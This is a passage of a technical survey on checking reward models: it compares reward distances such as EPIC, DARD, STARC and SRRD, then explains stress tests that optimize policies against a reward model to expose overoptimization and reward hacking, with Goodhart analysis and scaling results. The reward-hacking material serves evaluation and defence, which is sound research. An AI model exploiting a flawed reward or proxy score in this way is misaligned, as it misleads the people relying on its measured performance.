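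*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found an even weaker link between distance and results. It studied systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a policy on it, and revises the code. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between these rewards and the reference rewards supplied with 14 robot tasks. Average distances were roughly 0.2 to 0.45, well below the 0.65 to 0.74 for random rewards. But when they pooled the tasks in each of two groups, distance barely correlated with how a trained policy's score ranked within its task (−0.08 in one group and 0.08 in the other). On individual tasks the correlation was sometimes as strong as 0.4, but it could be positive or negative.

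This does not contradict the maze experiment, where the successful rewards had distances of at most 0.1 and the failures mostly above 0.4. Most of the rewards written by language models fell between those groups, where EPIC has not been shown to predict training results. The coverage also came only from competent policies, as it did when Mirage looked perfect. The systems also kept whichever reward trained the best policy by their own measure, which favours rewards that are easy to learn from, whether or not they are close to the reference.

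## Later reward distances and which one to use

Later distances address three weaknesses of EPIC. Its averages include transitions that can't happen, it can exaggerate or miss differences when actions have random outcomes, and its estimates become unreliable when the tester has only a small log of transitions.

### DARD: keeping to transitions that can happen

A learned reward's scores for impossible transitions are unreliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room.

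DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) draws next states from the environment's dynamics, meaning the probabilities of reaching each state after each action. It replaces the reward for a transition with

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here A is a randomly drawn action, S′ is a state the agent could reach by taking A in s, and S″ is a state it could reach by taking A in s′. The tester transforms both reward functions and converts the correlation between the transformed rewards into a distance, as in EPIC. Potential shaping cancels because each state's potential appears twice with opposite signs.

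The last term can still include an impossible transition. Suppose the data shows a robot turning left at a fork. S′ may be the corridor on the right, while S″ is a place beyond the left corridor that the robot can't reach from S′ in one step. Such a pair is at least closer to the training data than a random jump across the building.

The experiments used Bouncing Balls, in which an agent has to avoid moving obstacles, and Reacher, a simulated robot arm. The researchers measured each reward's distance from the true reward and then trained policies on it, repeating the process five times. These are the results when a random policy supplied the transitions:

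| Environment | Reward | DARD | EPIC | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Bouncing Balls | Random on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Learned from reward values | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Learned from comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Reacher | Random on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
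| Reacher | Learned from reward values | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Learned from comparisons | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The reward that is random on impossible transitions equals a shaped version of the true reward on all other transitions, so it trains good policies, but its EPIC distance from the true reward was large. In Reacher, the reward learned from comparisons had a slightly smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than the one learned from values, but it produced much worse policies.

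DARD ordered the learned rewards correctly in both environments. But in Reacher, it would be hard to predict from the distances under random coverage, 0.050 and 0.064, that the returns would be 82 and 33. With transitions from an expert policy, the same two rewards had distances of 0.184 and 0.251, so the good reward scored worse there than the bad one did under random coverage. A tester therefore can't set a pass threshold under one coverage distribution and reuse it under another. The Bouncing Balls test also favored DARD, because the researchers gave the reward models input features chosen to cause trouble on impossible transitions.

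DARD needs a simulator or a learned model of the dynamics. Learned models mostly gave similar distances, but in Reacher under expert coverage, using one reduced the distance from 0.184 to 0.143 for the reward learned from values. An inaccurate dynamics model can therefore make a reward look better than it is. DARD also works poorly when all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward, as in PointMaze, because small errors in the reward model then dominate the comparison. Its designers did not prove a limit on regret, and they recommend it only where the dynamics will stay much the same in use.

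### STARC: removing differences that no policy can affect

Like potential shaping and scaling, S′-redistribution is a harmless change to a reward function. It moves reward from one possible outcome of an action to another without changing the action's average reward. In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and S′-redistribution. EPIC and DARD don't remove S′-redistribution.

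Suppose an agent presses a left or right button, and a fair coin then decides whether it goes to state A or state B. The true reward is 1 for pressing left, plus 10 for arriving at A or minus 10 for arriving at B. The rewards for arriving at A or B average zero whichever button the agent presses, so only the choice of button affects the expected reward. The following distances give equal weight to every combination of state, button and next state.

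| Reward model | EPIC distance | STARC distance | Policy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards the wrong button, same coin payments | 0.05 | 1 | The worst one |
| Rewards the right button, reversed coin payments | 0.999 | 0 | The best one |

The coin payments are so large that they almost completely determine the EPIC distance. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that redistribution alone can turn any reward function into two versions whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1.

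STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances. The calculation has three steps:

1. Canonicalization rewrites each reward function so that two of them become identical if, and only if, they differ just by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The rewriting has to be linear, and the result has to rank policies as the original did.
2. Normalization divides the canonical reward by a measure of its size, which removes scaling. A canonical reward of zero everywhere stays as it is.
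3. A metric measures how far apart the two results are. It can be a norm, such as straight-line distance, or anything that stays within constant factors of one.

The simplest canonicalization, called value-adjusted levelling (VAL), uses any fixed policy π:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S') - V^{\pi}(s)\big]$$

$V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average return of a run that starts in s and follows π. The formula averages over the next states the action can lead to, so the result depends only on the state and the action. It measures how much better it is to take the action once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. In the button example, with a policy that presses at random, the left button gets 0.5, the right button gets −0.5, and the coin payments disappear.

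*STARC* proves that every distance in the family is both sound and complete. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for a policy's average return under the true reward $R_1$, and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average return under the reward model $R_2$. A distance *d* is sound if there is a constant *U* such that, whenever the reward model rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

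The left side is the true return lost by switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$. Soundness means that if the distance is small, switching to a policy that the reward model rates at least as high loses at most a small share of the range in true return between the best and worst policies.

Completeness is the reverse guarantee. There is a positive constant *L* such that, for any two reward functions, the reward model approves at least one switch with

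$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2) \ge L\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

A large distance therefore means that some approved switch would do substantial harm, although training may never make that switch. EPIC is not complete, since it gives the harmless model in the button example a distance of 0.999.

EPIC isn't sound either, even though Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on regret for it. Their limit is proportional to the size of the rewards, whereas soundness compares regret with the range of returns. In the button example the typical reward is about 10, but with a discount factor of 0.5 the best policy's return is only 2 higher than the worst's. If the coin payments grow from 10 to 1,000, the EPIC distance of the wrong-button model falls from 0.05 to 0.0005. The size of the rewards grows by the same factor, so the limit on regret doesn't change, and the worst policy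 still scores highest under the reward model.

Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree to within constant factors, so the tester can choose among many versions of STARC. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses one as its standard. For each reward, it finds the smallest equivalent version, measured by the square root of the sum of squares, and scales it. The distance is half the straight-line distance between the two scaled rewards, so it runs from 0 to 1. The constants *U* and *L* depend on the environment, so no single value of the distance counts as safe everywhere.

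### How well STARC works in practice

*STARC* compares the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. It measures how closely each distance correlates with the regret from optimizing one reward of a pair instead of the other. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance based on VAL. All three used the same norm for scaling and for the final distance.

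The correlation also depended on the choice of norm. Using sums of absolute values raised the VAL correlation to 0.873, while an unsuitable pair of norms reduced the correlation for EPIC's canonicalization to 0.052. A tester who changes the published formulas should therefore check the new version on rewards with known regret.

The experiment computed EPIC and DARD with equal weight on all transitions, including the many that were impossible in these environments. A simpler method that removed shaping but not redistribution did about as well as VAL when it weighted transitions by how likely they were. Much of STARC's advantage may therefore come from ignoring impossible transitions. The reward functions were also random rather than learned, so the correlations don't show how the distances compare on the errors that learned reward models make.

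In small environments, the distance can be calculated exactly. In large ones, the tester has to sample next states and train a neural network to estimate $V^{\pi}$ for each reward function. *STARC* tried this on Reacher with five hand-written rewards, using a scale from 0 to 2. The distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. A reward with a second, false target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the negative of the true reward 1.71.

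The order is right, but the numbers can't be used as distances. Two equivalent rewards got an estimate of 0.90, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.6, so a reward model that scored 0.90 in the Reacher set-up could have been perfect. The researchers attribute the gap to estimation noise, which always increases the distance because the calculation adds up absolute differences. A tester can measure this effect by including a shaped copy of the true reward in every comparison.

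Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that estimating $V^{\pi}$ takes many rounds of calculation and can require about as much computation as training a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid. The objection is weaker when the tester can use a simple fixed policy and a fast simulator.

### SRRD: working from a small log of transitions

EPIC, DARD and STARC all assume that the tester can calculate the reward for any transition they choose. Sometimes the tester has only a log, such as hospital records, with a reward attached to each recorded transition. EPIC's sample formula divides by the number of transitions that should be present, so missing ones distort its averages.

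Nyanhongo and colleagues demonstrate this with eight states and a constant reward of 1, to which they added random shaping. Canonicalization should reduce every version to the same value, and it did when all transitions were present. The results had a standard deviation of 2.84 when about a third of the transitions were missing, and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

Their alternative is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which takes its averages over transitions that the log is likely to contain:

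$$\begin{aligned}&R(s,a,s') - \bar R(s,S_2) + \gamma\big[\bar R(s',S_1) - \bar R(S_3,S_4)\big]\\ &+ \gamma\big[\bar R(S_3,S_6) - \bar R(S_2,S_6)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\bar R(S_1,S_5) - \bar R(S_4,S_5)\big]\end{aligned}$$

Here $\bar R(X,Y)$ is the average reward, over actions, for moving from X to Y. $S_1$ is the set of states that follow s′, and $S_2$ is the set of non-terminal states that follow s. $S_3$ contains the starting states of all recorded transitions, and $S_4$ contains the states that follow them. $S_5$ contains the states that follow $S_1$, and $S_6$ contains those that follow $S_2$. The first line resembles EPIC, but its sets of next states differ, so some shaping would remain without the other four terms, which cancel it. Only the averages from $S_3$ to $S_6$ and from $S_4$ to $S_5$ pair states that may not follow each other, and the log is likely to contain at least some of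 those pairs.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that SRRD's worst-case shaping error is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's if few of the ordinary forward transitions are missing. But they measure the error relative to the largest value each distance's formula could produce, which is proportional to the number of terms in the formula. SRRD has eight terms and DARD has four, so the advantage over DARD in this theorem appears to come from the longer formula, and the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

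One experiment compared separate logs from a reward function and a shaped version of it, on a 20-by-20 grid and in a version of Bouncing Balls. The two rewards are equivalent, so the correct distance is 0. SRRD approached 0 with fewer recorded transitions than DARD or EPIC needed. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, so that the logs covered less than 10% of conceivable transitions, EPIC did hardly better than comparing the rewards without canonicalization. The experiment tests only whether equivalent rewards get a distance near 0, so a useless distance that always gave 0 would pass.

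Another experiment tested whether the distances could distinguish agents by their reward functions. The researchers inferred or specified reward functions for several agents, then identified each agent by finding the labelled reward functions closest to its own. The experiment covered seven settings, including the video game StarCraft II and intensive-care records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. With hand-written rewards in StarCraft II, for example, SRRD identified 76.5% of the agents correctly, compared with 67.4% for EPIC and 69.5% for DARD.

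SRRD is therefore a reasonable choice for comparing logs, but neither experiment tested whether it predicts the true return of a trained policy, which someone checking a reward model needs to know. SRRD is also slower than EPIC. With samples of 1,000 transitions and 1,000 state-action pairs, EPIC takes on the order of a million operations, while SRRD and DARD each take on the order of a billion.

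### What the distances become for a language model

A language model that gives one answer to each prompt is a much simpler case than a robot. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) treats this case as a one-step process, where the step is giving the whole answer. The form of a reward distance here follows from the definitions above.

Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x. Every run ends in the same final state, which is why shaping can add only a number that depends on the prompt. The action has one outcome, so there is nothing to redistribute. The value of the final state is 0, and the value of the prompt is the average score of the policy's answers to it. VAL therefore becomes

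$$c(r)(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y')\big]$$

Canonicalization subtracts the prompt's mean score. DARD's formula gives the same result if the tester draws the random actions from the policy's answers to that prompt. The usual definitions of EPIC and DARD draw actions independently of the state, which here would mean scoring answers that were written for unrelated prompts as if they answered this one.

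The tester then calculates one correlation over all answers to all prompts and converts it into a distance as EPIC does. In the following invented example, two prompts have two answers each.

| | True reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, first answer | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Prompt 1, second answer | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt 2, first answer | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Prompt 2, second answer | 1 | 3 | 10 |
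| Correlation of raw scores | | 0.80 | −0.87 |
| Correlation after subtracting each prompt's mean | | −1 | 1 |
| Distance | | 1 | 0 |

Model A has a high raw correlation because it correctly gives higher scores to the first prompt's answers, but it ranks both pairs of answers in the wrong order. Model B's raw scores match the true reward poorly, yet training on them would produce exactly the same preferences as training on the true reward.

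Unlike pairwise accuracy, this distance depends on the gaps between scores, and it allows only one scale for all prompts. If a reward model exaggerates differences on mathematics prompts and compresses them on others, its distance from the true reward increases even if it ranks every answer correctly. This sensitivity to scale is appropriate for training, where a policy may improve on some prompts while getting worse on others, but irrelevant to best-of-n sampling.

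The same sensitivity causes a problem when the ground truth is only right or wrong. Suppose two right answers and one wrong answer have true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the reward model scores them 3, 2 and 0. The model ranks both right answers above the wrong one, but the distance is 0.17 because it gives the two right answers different scores while their true rewards are equal. One of them may be better in a way the labels don't capture. With right-or-wrong labels, accuracy and best-of-k correctness are easier to interpret.

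Extreme scores can also dominate the correlation. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had reward models score single-token answers to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models' scores differed greatly in scale and range, and a few answers scored far above the rest. The researchers compared the models by Kendall's tau, which uses only the order of the answers. If the distance and Kendall's tau disagree sharply, the tester should look at the highest and lowest scores. Using the same number of answers for every prompt also helps, because otherwise prompts with few answers count for too little.

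STARC's guarantees are of little use here because they require some weight on every possible action, and no sample can include every possible text. A distance measured on the starting policy's answers, like held-out accuracy, is weak evidence about answers that appear only after training.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) applied a STARC distance to language models. They trained small models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and then tried to recover that reward from pairs of outputs written before and after training. They subtracted one overall mean from the scores instead of each prompt's mean, so differences between prompts still affected their distances.

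The paper compared two standard methods with four versions that gave extra weight to pairs the recovered reward got wrong or nearly tied. On Pythia-410M, the version that best recognized the preferred outputs had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.802, but its distance of 0.822 was the second-largest of the six. The smallest distance, 0.628, came from a version with an F1 score of 0.757. The published figures contradict the paper's text, which attributes the smallest distance to the version with the best F1 score.

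Patel and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-360M, another small language model, on recovered rewards. About 6% of its outputs were toxic with a reward from their new approach, compared with 9% with a reward from a standard approach and 4% with the true reward. They did not train policies on all six rewards, so we can't tell from the study whether the distance or the F1 score was the better guide.

### Choosing a distance

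Which distance to use depends mainly on which transitions the tester can score and whether the dynamics will change. All of these distances are more reliable for comparing reward models under the same conditions than for deciding whether a single model is good enough. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, used EPIC to compare vision-language reward models before and after fine-tuning. The distance to the true reward fell in every environment.

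Two controls make a distance easier to interpret. A shaped copy of the true reward should score close to 0, and a random reward shows what distance to expect between unrelated rewards. Neither control can reveal a fault in the true reward itself. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted policy that hopped while facing backwards earned a comparable reward.

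| What the tester has | What the tester wants to know | Suitable distance | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards can score any transition, even an impossible one | Whether the rewards agree if the dynamics may change | EPIC | Learned rewards may be meaningless on impossible transitions |
| A simulator or a good model of the dynamics | How learned rewards compare if the dynamics stay the same | DARD | No limit on regret; poor when neighbouring transitions have similar rewards |
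| A small environment with known dynamics | Whether the rewards rank all policies alike | STARC, calculated exactly | The safe distance differs between environments |
| A large environment where the tester can run a policy | The same, approximately | STARC with VAL | Noise can make equivalent rewards look far apart |
| Only a log of transitions and their rewards | Which rewards resemble each other | SRRD | Not tested as a predictor of trained policies' returns |
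| Only the total reward of each run | A rough comparison | Episode return correlation | Misleading if runs start in different states |
| Several scored answers to each prompt | Whether a language reward model has the right order and spacing | Correlation after subtracting each prompt's mean | Covers only the kinds of answer sampled |

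## Optimizing against the reward model to find where it fails

Held-out accuracy and reward distances depend on answers or movements the tester has already collected, while a stress test uses an optimizer to produce new ones. The tester optimizes against the reward model a little harder at each step and scores the results with both the reward model and the true reward. Both scores usually rise at first. If the reward model's score then keeps rising while the true reward falls, overoptimization has begun, and the tester can examine the answers from that stage to find what the reward model overrates.

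### Running the test

The tester needs a true reward that can score whatever the optimizer produces, such as a programmed reward, an automatic checker or a gold model. The test then has six steps:

1. Choose prompts that the reward model did not see in training. Sample a large pool of answers to each one from the starting policy, and score every answer with both the reward model and the true reward.
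2. For n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, calculate the average of both scores over the answers that best-of-n sampling would pick.
3. Plot both averages against KL divergence. Find where the true reward stops keeping up with the reward model's score and where it peaks, and resample the prompts to get margins of error.
4. Train the policy on the reward model by reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty. Save it at regular intervals, and score new answers from each saved version in both ways.
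5. Freeze the reward model, train fresh policies on it, and score them with the true reward.
6. Read the answers that have the highest reward-model scores and the lowest true rewards.

Best-of-n sampling comes first because it involves no training run that could go wrong, and one pool of answers serves for every n. Gao and colleagues averaged over all the subsets of n answers that can be drawn from the pool. If a pool of N answers is ranked by the reward model from lowest (1) to highest (N), the answer with rank i is the best of a random subset with probability

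$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

With four answers and n = 2, there are six subsets. The answer the reward model scores highest wins three of them, the second wins two and the third wins one. The tester multiplies each answer's true reward by its probability of winning and adds up the results. When n equals the pool size N, the estimate depends on a single answer per prompt, so the pool should be several times larger than the largest n.

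The horizontal axis uses the usual formula for best-of-n sampling, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper limit on the true KL divergence. Suppose a policy gives each of two answers half the time. Best-of-n sampling can at most make it always give the preferred answer, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, yet the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the policy's most common answer is far below 1, which means the samples almost never repeat. Long texts usually meet this condition, but one-word answers don't.

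For short answers, Beirami and colleagues prove another upper limit. It is the average, over the chosen answers, of

$$\log\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

where p is the starting policy's probability of giving the chosen answer. In the two-answer case, this approaches log 2 as n grows. The tester can calculate both limits and use the lower one.

### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured these curves in 2022, using GPT-3 models and a gold reward model as the truth. Most of their experiments optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters that answered general instructions. They found that simple formulas described the gold score R if they used the square root of the KL divergence, written d here. For best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning respectively, the formulas are

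$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

A larger α means faster improvement, and a larger β means the improvement runs out sooner. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). The formula for the reinforcement learning curve probably fails for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

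Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results accurately. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to existing data, because a flexible enough formula can fit almost any curve.

The following invented example has α = 1 and β = 0.25, so the true reward is R = d(1 − 0.25d). We assume the reward model's score rises as 1.2d.

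| n | KL divergence | d | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 3,000 | 7.01 | 2.65 | 3.18 | 0.90 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The true reward peaks near n = 147, but most of the gain comes much earlier. Going from 16 answers to 147 takes nine times the computation and adds only 0.10. The best of 3,000 answers is no better than the best of 16, although the reward model scores it almost twice as high. A tester who stopped at n = 147 would see no decline, and at n = 1,000 the decline is only 0.05, which would be easy to miss with a small test set.

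Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so larger reward models withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but using four times as much new data improved it substantially.

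### Noise and systematic error

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use a classification of several reasons this happens. In the mildest, regressional Goodhart, the reward model's score is the true reward plus random noise, so picking the output with the highest score partly selects for noise that raised the score.

Suppose the score S is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed. The expected true reward of an answer with score s is then

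$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid S=s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the true reward has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, the fraction at the end is 2/3. An answer that scores 3 points above average should therefore have a true reward 2 points above average, which is less than a tester might expect. But the fraction is always positive, so a higher score always means a higher expected true reward. This kind of noise makes optimization less effective but can't make the true reward fall. Wen and colleagues' formula linking accuracy to the share of real improvement depends on the same assumption.

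Since the gold scores did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that something else was involved, probably extremal Goodhart, where the reward model has learned a rule that works on ordinary answers but fails on unusual ones. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps. They suggest that the gap between the slope of the reward model's score and α measures the loss to noise, and that β mostly measures the loss to extremal errors. On this reading, the invented example loses 0.27 to noise and 0.46 to extremal errors at n = 16, and 0.63 to noise and 2.50 to extremal errors at n = 60,000.

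The argument depends on the noise being normal or confined to a very narrow range. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores it perfectly except for a glitch that adds 10 points to one answer in 1,000, regardless of quality. The highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average true quality of 2.27, because the 100 rarely include a glitched one. Among 1,000 answers, at least one glitched answer is usually present and gets selected, so the extra optimization lowers average quality to 1.37, even though the errors are independent of quality.

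Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the independent errors are light-tailed (extreme values are very rare), the true reward keeps rising as the tester demands ever higher scores, provided that it has no upper limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed (extreme values are much more likely) and the true reward is not, the average true reward returns in the limit to that of the starting policy, because all the optimization goes into selecting errors.

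Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. The scores Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. They also searched directly for high-scoring text and found nothing above 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. That text was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This suggests that independent, heavy-tailed errors were not a problem for that model. But they acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality, and the model could still systematically overrate a particular kind of bad answer.

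An imperfect reward model doesn't always lead to overoptimization. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* that a reward model with wrong scores still picks the best answer if it always ranks the answers correctly. Even when the ranking is sometimes wrong, the true reward falls only once the optimization is strong enough for the errors to outweigh the gains.

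### How much optimization the training data supports

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of training data on these curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the limit on KL divergence, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

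$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The derivation treats optimization as picking the best of many normally distributed answers. The best of n such answers is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average, and a policy that may move by K nats can do about as well as picking from e^K answers. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. If only a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the reward model can help choose among at most about 2pM. With σ for the standard deviation of the true reward, the upper limit on the gain is therefore

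$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Suppose σ = 1 and p = 0.01. With 10,000 comparisons, the gain can be at most 3.26, even if we allow more than 5.3 nats of KL divergence. With 100,000 comparisons, the limit is 3.90, so ten times the data raises it by only a fifth.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label pairs of answers. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of those pairs. For each reward model, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at any n. For the smallest reward models, a linear function of √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. For the larger ones, it explained between 97% and 99%. When random noise reversed about a third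 of the labels, the function of √(log M) explained about 95% or 96%.

The experiment is good evidence that the gain grows very slowly with more data, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest reward models, log M without the square root explained 99.0% of the variation, and with noisy labels it fit slightly better than the proposed formula. For the two larger sizes, the formula with the square root fit better when the labels were free of noise. Each fit uses only ten reward models.

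Aouad and colleagues advise setting K at about log(pM). For best-of-n sampling, K is close to log n − 1, so n can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. With p = 0.01, n is about 270 for 10,000 comparisons and 2,700 for 100,000. Testers seldom know p, but they can find the peak for one reward model by experiment, then use the rule to estimate where it will be after adding data. That estimate is only a starting point for the next stress test. The published fits are for the peak's height, not its location, and the theory puts an upper bound on the gain but doesn't predict how far the true reward falls beyond the peak. The experiments covered best-of-n sampling and a similar method that reweights stored answers, but not policy training.

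### Reducing the curves to one number

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compare many reward models by their degree of overoptimization, γ. They fit the best-of-n formula to both the true reward and the reward model's score, then divide the area between the two fitted curves by the area under the true-reward curve. γ is 0 when the curves coincide.

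In the invented example, γ is 0.55 if the test stops at n = 16, 1.02 at n = 1,000, and 1.54 at n = 60,000. A value of γ is therefore meaningful only when compared with others measured up to the same n and with scores on the same scale.

Kim and colleagues measured γ for 14 public reward models on 500 mathematics problems, with 1,024 answers to each problem and correctness as the ground truth. Differences in γ explained more than 70% of the variation in the accuracy of policies trained with PPO. The measure also closely tracked the results of best-of-64 sampling, but this is weaker evidence because γ is itself calculated from best-of-n results, so part of the agreement is automatic.

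Measuring γ took over 500,000 evaluations per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that could predict it with fewer. They compared 16 ways of building a test set. Scores on sets that paired a right answer written by a person with a wrong one from a language model, as the first RewardBench did for mathematics, explained at most 3% of the variation in γ. One likely reason is the difference in length, since the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407. Scores on sets that used three right and three wrong answers from a variety of models, and required every right answer to outscore every wrong one, explained 94% of the variation for one policy and 84% for the other.

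However, the test designs that predicted γ best were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design explained about 90% of the variation in γ and 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 83% of the variation in PPO results. With so few reward models, that difference could be due to chance. Still, Kim and colleagues sensibly recommend using γ to check a benchmark rather than designing the benchmark to match it, since γ also depends on how the optimization was done.

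### Training policies on the frozen reward model

Reinforcement learning can reach answers that are too rare for best-of-n sampling to find, because each update builds on earlier ones. The trained policy's KL divergence from the original policy has no formula, so the tester has to estimate it from answers sampled from the trained policy.

KL divergences are not comparable between reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence, both to improve the gold score and to start reducing it. A policy can increase its KL divergence by changing its wording in ways that affect neither score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. The peak at 4 nats in the invented example therefore doesn't show when to stop a PPO run. Plotting the gold score against the reward model's score is a better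 way to compare the methods. When Gao and colleagues did this, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

In the same experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the reward model's score but did not measurably raise the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings, but it supports leaving the penalty out of a stress test, where the aim is to see the gold score decline.

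When a reward model is learned while a policy trains on it, that policy's success is weak evidence about the reward, as the maze experiment with AIRL showed. McKinney and colleagues tested this more systematically. They froze each learned reward, trained a randomly initialized policy on it, and scored that policy with the true reward. Their first environment was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and they generated the preferences from the true reward. They varied the original policy's total training during reward learning from 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward.

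Training for longer between comparisons improved the original policies but made the new ones worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a policy trained this way soon produces mostly good movements, so the reward model sees few bad or mediocre ones. The reward model would then give poor guidance to a new policy, which starts out moving badly. A developer who judged these reward models by how well the original policies performed would have preferred the ones that were worst for retraining.

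In a second environment, an agent earns reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original policies rarely left that room, so the data hardly covered the other one, and some reward models accidentally gave parts of it a very high score. Many new policies went to the other room and earned almost no true reward. Others did much better than the original policy, so a single retraining run could have suggested either failure or success. The test therefore includes training several policies from different random starting points. The explanation for HalfCheetah may not apply everywhere, because both environments have very simple true rewards and longer training did not significantly increase failures in the second one.

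A stress test should also run for at least as long as the training that the developer plans. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that corrects a faulty reward function by adding a term learned from preferences. The researchers trained new policies on the corrected rewards from different random starting points, and for longer than they had during the correction. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy, the new policies remained close to optimal. The paper still recommends training later policies for the same number of steps as during the correction, because a corrected reward may not stay valid under longer training.

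### Searching directly for bad answers with high scores

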